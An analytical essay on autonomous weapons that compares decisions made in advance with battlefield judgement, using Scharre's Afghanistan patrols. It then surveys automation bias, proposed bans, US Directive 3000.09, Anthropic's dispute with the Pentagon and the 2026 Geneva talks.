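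Campbell's superiors did not know about the children. Refusal matters in a different way when the people giving orders know that the orders are criminal. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and villagers, helped to rescue some of the villagers and reported the killing. A weapon with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor would not give in to pressure from comrades, but removing the governor is easier than finding an army of soldiers willing to follow criminal orders.

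A leader who needs fewer people to carry out a massacre has fewer who might refuse or report it. Suppose a massacre needs 20 soldiers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a single operator can do the same thing with a swarm of drones, the chance is 5%. Soldiers in a close-knit unit do not decide independently, and they may all keep quiet, so 64% is probably too high.

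Comrades can also stop a crime before it happens. Arkin told Scharre a third-hand story about a Marine who was about to commit an atrocity until his lieutenant said, "Marines don't do that." Arkin would like software on a soldier's rifle to give a similar nudge, though he admits that a moment of doubt could get a soldier killed. The idea is attractive because the soldier would still make the decision and be responsible for it, but he may heed a rifle less than a lieutenant he respects.

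Machines could do more than soldiers to expose crimes. Many soldiers are reluctant to report a comrade, and some Australian soldiers apparently planted evidence beside the dead. A continuous recording would have made planting evidence much harder. It could also preserve evidence that soldiers miss or forget. If Scharre had fired too early, a recording might have let a Pashto speaker work out later what the man had been saying. Recordings would also supply the missing evidence about encounters in which nobody fired.

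Filler warns that tracing a decision does not by itself hold anyone accountable for it. A log can show that a weapon classified a man as hostile with 90% confidence, but an investigator still has to ask who chose that threshold and whether it was reasonable. The army would usually own the log and could classify it as secret or delete it, so outside investigators would need a right to see it and a copy that the unit could not alter. Armies could get most of these benefits without autonomous weapons by putting cameras and microphones on soldiers and on the weapons they already control.

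## Which decisions can people make in advance?

When an army replaces a soldier with an autonomous weapon, people still decide whom it may attack, but they decide earlier and without seeing the person. Designers choose what the weapon can recognise and how certain it must be before it fires, perhaps years before anyone uses it. The people who write the rules of engagement decide what it may attack in a particular war. The commander who launches it chooses the task, the place and the time. On the mountain, Scharre could put off his decision until he heard the goatherd sing, but all of these people would have had to make theirs before then.

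In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He thinks the usual question of whether a human is "in the loop" puts too much weight on the last moments before a strike. He is right that much of the judgement comes earlier. But someone who buries a landmine and walks away is also "in control" in this sense, so the claim is little help in judging whether the control is good enough. That depends on whether the people who made the early decisions knew enough to make them well.

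### What counts as one attack

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. A weapon may establish facts, such as whether a signal matches a stored pattern, but the law does not require it to reach legal conclusions. An army can therefore lawfully use a machine that cannot judge proportionality, as long as the person who launches it can judge beforehand that its attacks will be lawful. The manual adds that this person may have to take more precautions as the weapon does more by itself, such as monitoring it or making sure that it switches itself off after a certain time.

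How far ahead a commander can judge depends partly on what counts as a single attack. The first Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". In *Army of None*, Scharre points out that the plural "acts" allows one attack to include several engagements, so a commander need not approve every target separately. But an attack has limits in time and space. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, told Scharre that an attack does not include a whole campaign.

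These limits matter because commanders have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each attack. A commander can reasonably estimate both for an attack on the armoured vehicles on one road this morning. He cannot do so for every fighter a weapon might attack in a province over a summer, because he does not know who will be near them. If he called the whole summer one attack, he would appear to make the legal judgement but would lack the facts it requires.

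The law sets no general limit on how many hours or square kilometres a decision made in advance can cover, and it has no rule for drones as exact as the one for unanchored contact mines. Under a Hague Convention of 1907, navies may lay these mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

### The day before each patrol

A commander planning Scharre's two patrols could have known quite a lot about the people his men would meet, but not about any particular person.

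| Patrol | What a commander could have known the day before | What depended on the day |
|---|---|---|
| The girl | Fighters were probably crossing by these routes. People lived in the valley and would be out with their animals, children included. Some of them might report strangers. | A farmer saw the team's heads above the rocks. A girl of five or six walked round the men with a radio. Fighters may or may not have been preparing an attack already. |
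| The goatherd | Herders, woodcutters and foreign fighters all used the area. Many local men carried rifles, and insurgents sometimes posed as herders. | One man walked towards the patrol and dropped out of sight. He seemed to be alone, and he was singing. |

The most important decision about the girl did not depend on anything in the right-hand column. Anyone who knew there were children in the valley could have decided the day before that nobody should shoot a small child for watching the patrol or reporting on it. The Rangers had in effect made that decision before they left their base, since the idea of shooting her never came up. A commander could give the same order to a machine. He would not need to foresee the goats or the radio, though he would still have trouble with rarer cases, such as a child carrying a bomb.

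Nobody could have decided about the goatherd in the same way. A commander knew the day before that a man with goats might be a herder or a scout, and Scharre still couldn't tell which this man was when he looked through his rifle scope. A cautious commander could have ordered the weapon to hold fire unless a man attacked first. That would have saved the herder, but it would also have let a real insurgent fire first at Nick or Johnny. A less cautious order would have protected the Rangers better but endangered every herder on the mountain. The commander could have chosen which mistake to risk, but only someone who was there could find out that neither risk was necessary.

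He could also have sent no autonomous weapon to that mountain, or sent one that could only watch. People can make this decision in advance too, and they only need to know what the place is like.

### Submarines and radars

Suppose instead that a navy at war sends an unmanned vessel to hunt enemy submarines in a stretch of open ocean. The day before, its commander can find out where his own side's submarines are, whether neutral navies operate in the area and what the enemy's submarines sound like. A submarine is a military object whoever is on board, and civilians have little reason to be 200 metres underwater. A neutral submarine might still stray into the area. An enemy crew might also surface to surrender, although a weapon that attacks only submerged submarines would avoid most of that problem. The commander has to know a lot about submarines and shipping, but the decision to attack depends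 very little on what a particular sailor intends.

Even strong critics of autonomous weapons accept this difference. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue against letting machines decide to kill in close ground combat. He thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

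An attack on air-defence radars is similar, except that the enemy will probably jam communications, so nobody can count on contacting the weapon after launch. The Harpy can find a radar without help by detecting its signal, but the signal does not show who is nearby. If the radar's crew parked beside an apartment building that morning, the commander may not know, and the weapon may be unable to detect it. The commander can reduce the risk by keeping the weapon away from towns or choosing a smaller warhead.

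Deptula gives an example of this kind of foresight in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He is a retired US Air Force general who commanded the force patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqis put anti-aircraft weapons next to sites protected by the law of war, expecting that this would keep the weapons safe. Deptula knew what stood beside the targets, so before his pilots took off he chose to arm them with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do their damage by hitting the target. He himself uses the story to show what precision can achieve, and expects autonomous weapons to improve on it.

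### Five limits

The difference between the mountain and the ocean suggests that before people launch a weapon, they need to settle what type of target it may attack, how large an area it may search and for how long, whether civilians are likely to be there, and whether anyone can call it back.

The type of target matters most, because it determines how much the weapon has to infer about people. A warship is still a warship an hour later, but a villager with a radio may be a lawful target while she is reporting and a protected civilian soon afterwards. The size of the area and the presence of civilians should be considered together, because a commander can check a small area for civilians but has to guess about a large one.

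Time matters because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose that in any hour there is a 10% chance of something happening that would have changed his mind, such as a family arriving or a unit surrendering. The chance that it has happened within *t* hours is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. That is less than 3% after 15 minutes, 23% after the two and a half hours a Harpy can stay in the air, and 92% after a day. The true rate will be much higher in a town than at sea, so no single time limit would suit both.

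Being able to recall a weapon partly makes up for old information. It also helps people follow the law of war, which requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They cannot do that if they can neither see nor reach the weapon. Jamming prevents recall, but it is also one of the best reasons to use an autonomous weapon. If the weapon became harmless as soon as it lost contact, the enemy could disarm it with a jammer. A better compromise is to make it harmless after a short delay, like the hour in the 1907 rule, and to set much tighter limits on targets and area for any weapon that nobody can recall.

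The limits do not work if one is missing. Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a Ukrainian quadcopter test whose planners chose a small area and a short time, and presumably thought no civilians were there, but set almost no limit on the type of target.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended similar restrictions for autonomous weapons that attack objects. Deveraux also wants commanders to work through a checklist of restrictions, setting most of them for each operation, because he thinks sweeping rules would make the weapons hard to use. Setting restrictions for each operation is reasonable for area and duration, which depend on the terrain and the enemy. It is riskier for the type of target, because a commander under pressure will be tempted to add "people" to the list of targets.

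### What a person who only approves can add

Another proposal is to let the machine find targets but have a person approve each attack. This could keep the judgement that Scharre exercised on the mountain, depending on what the person can see and how long he has to decide.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of the same problems. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made a similar mistake,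 even though they were trained.

A more recent and more disputed example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army knew the software was wrong about 10% of the time, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to verify every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each attack but added almost nothing beyond checking the target's sex.

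An army can truthfully report that a person approved every strike even if that person examined few of the targets. Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, ten of them harmless people, and a reviewer recognises seven in ten harmless people when he examines their cases properly. If he examines every case, three harmless people will remain on the list on average. If he is rushed, examines one case in five and approves the rest, he will catch an average of 1.4, and 8.6 will remain.

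The more drones an operator supervises, the less time he has for each decision. If he supervises 100 and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, he has six seconds per decision. Scharre took several minutes to decide about one man, and moved along the rocks to see and hear better. An operator who receives a still picture labelled "scout, 90%" sees only what the machine has selected and would not hear the song.

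Ramos's experience shows that even a person on the spot can be in this position. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. The shots went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions between the reports might have helped, but that a person should still decide. His mistake doesn't refute that, but it shows that an approval is only as reliable as the information behind it. Every report he had pointed the same way, and he had nothing independent to check them against.

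Approval can be very useful when the approver has another source of information, enough time and real freedom to refuse. Petrov had all three to some degree. He could, for example, ask the radar operators what they saw. An army could also measure how well approval works, for instance by putting known mistakes into the list during exercises and counting how many its operators caught.

### Bans, and the case against them

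In *Army of None*, Scharre discusses a narrower rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. He thinks armies would lose less by accepting it than by giving up autonomous weapons altogether, because they rarely need to attack people faster than a human can decide. He also points out that a crew can escape a weapon that targets tanks by leaving their tank and running, but people have no similar way to stop being targets of a weapon that targets people. The ICRC wants the same ban, and would also prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. It repeated both demands in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

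This proposal would have kept autonomous weapons away from the girl and the goatherd without a specific rule for either, and it would still allow the submarine hunt. But weapons aimed at vehicles also kill people, and civilians drive trucks that look much like military ones. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that attacks vehicles may need only a software update to attack people. Inspectors would find it harder to check how a drone might be reprogrammed than to count missiles.

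A wider ban would cover every weapon that selects its own targets. It would be simpler to state, but it would include the Harpy, the CAPTOR mine and, depending on the wording, the guns warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Forbidding a weapon to shoot at a missile would achieve little, because a missile has no intentions to misread. The main campaigners now ask for something narrower. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations call for a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that one of them, the coalition Stop Killer Robots, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. This is close to the ICRC's position.

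Deptula opposes bans and new legal restrictions on autonomous weapons. He thinks existing law already governs how armies may use these weapons, and that more precise weapons with better sensors will kill fewer civilians. Unmanned aircraft can also circle for longer before they attack. His main argument is that a country that gave up autonomous weapons while its rivals kept them would be more likely to lose a war. Russia and China are developing them, and he does not expect either country to respect a treaty. He would rather deter enemies through military strength, and would accept voluntary guidelines and shared standards for testing.

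The history of other weapons gives him some support. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, because they feared having to fight an enemy that had never joined it. But the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held. Armies gave up little by accepting it, as they had other ways to do the same job. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people will probably last only if armies come to believe that they would give up little by accepting it too. The war in Ukraine, where jamming is constant and both sides are short of soldiers, makes that less likely than it was when Scharre wrote his book.

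Deptula's legal argument is weaker. He says that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they select their targets, but a weapon that selects every warm body in a valley is still indiscriminate. His case is strongest for weapons used against radars, ships and missiles, which the narrower ban would still allow. He gives no specific reason why an army needs an autonomous weapon to decide whether to attack a man with goats.

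### American policy in December 2026

US policy allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version that Scharre helped to draft. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Several senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons before the military develops them, and testers must show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

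The directive leaves open what "appropriate" means. This has an advantage, since the appropriate level for a torpedo in mid-ocean differs from the level for a rifle above a village. But a phrase that fits every weapon also gives a commander little help with any of them. Deveraux notes that the directive has much more to say about developing weapons than about using them. He would fill the gap by defining human judgement across the whole process, from design to the investigation of mistakes, under four headings:

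- **Certification:** the military would train and certify the people who plan missions for autonomous weapons.
- **Authority:** a commander whose certified staff had properly planned a lawful mission would have exercised enough judgement to launch.
- **Restrictions:** planners would limit the targets and situations for each mission.
- **Accountability:** the military would investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, as it does with aviation accidents.

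This is more useful than arguing about loops, and it would suit the submarine hunt very well. The second heading is too optimistic about the mountain case. A trained staff could have planned a lawful patrol there in great detail and still known nothing about the one man who mattered. When a decision depends on something planners cannot know, good planning alone cannot supply enough judgement, so the restrictions would have to keep the weapon from making that decision.

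On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update might cut testing short or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need only an update, but acknowledges that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

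In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements may both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. But a person monitoring an attack that a machine has already started has even less time to judge it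 than a person approving one.

Congress may itself define what human judgement requires. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that includes a definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These requirements are sensible, but it is unclear how operators could stop a weapon that has lost its radio link. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had still not passed the bill and that its future was uncertain.

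Written rules also depend on designers following them. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said the requirements were not aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if the army is going to rely on judgements that people make years before an attack, these findings are a worrying sign of how carefully people make them.

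### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also set limits in advance, and one is in court over whether the Pentagon may punish it for doing so. Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, drawing on the company's court filing, reports that Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the Pentagon.

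Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech, and struck down one designation. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had still not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably rehear the case.

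Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military should make operational decisions and says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The Pentagon worries that a supplier could interfere with a system soldiers depend on. Trump's June memorandum makes it policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military is using, or prevent its use.

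There is a good democratic argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often its product fails, and refusing to sell it for a job it does badly is ordinary professional judgement. Anthropic's restriction is too broad, because it covers lethal autonomous warfare in general without distinguishing hunting submarines from hunting people. The Pentagon's phrase, "all lawful uses", permits too much. It would include shooting the girl if soldiers had recognised her radio and the law allowed it, so any further restraint would have to come from the Pentagon's own policies and orders.

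### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols include restrictions on mines and a ban on blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal form.

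Most countries at the conference wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the agreed text uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states can hold up an agreement.

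Before the conference, the experts had already agreed on elements that such an instrument could contain, though not on its legal status. The conference president said that it should become clear over the next two years which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Until the experts finish, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon will have to work out its limits from the existing law of war and any orders from his own military.
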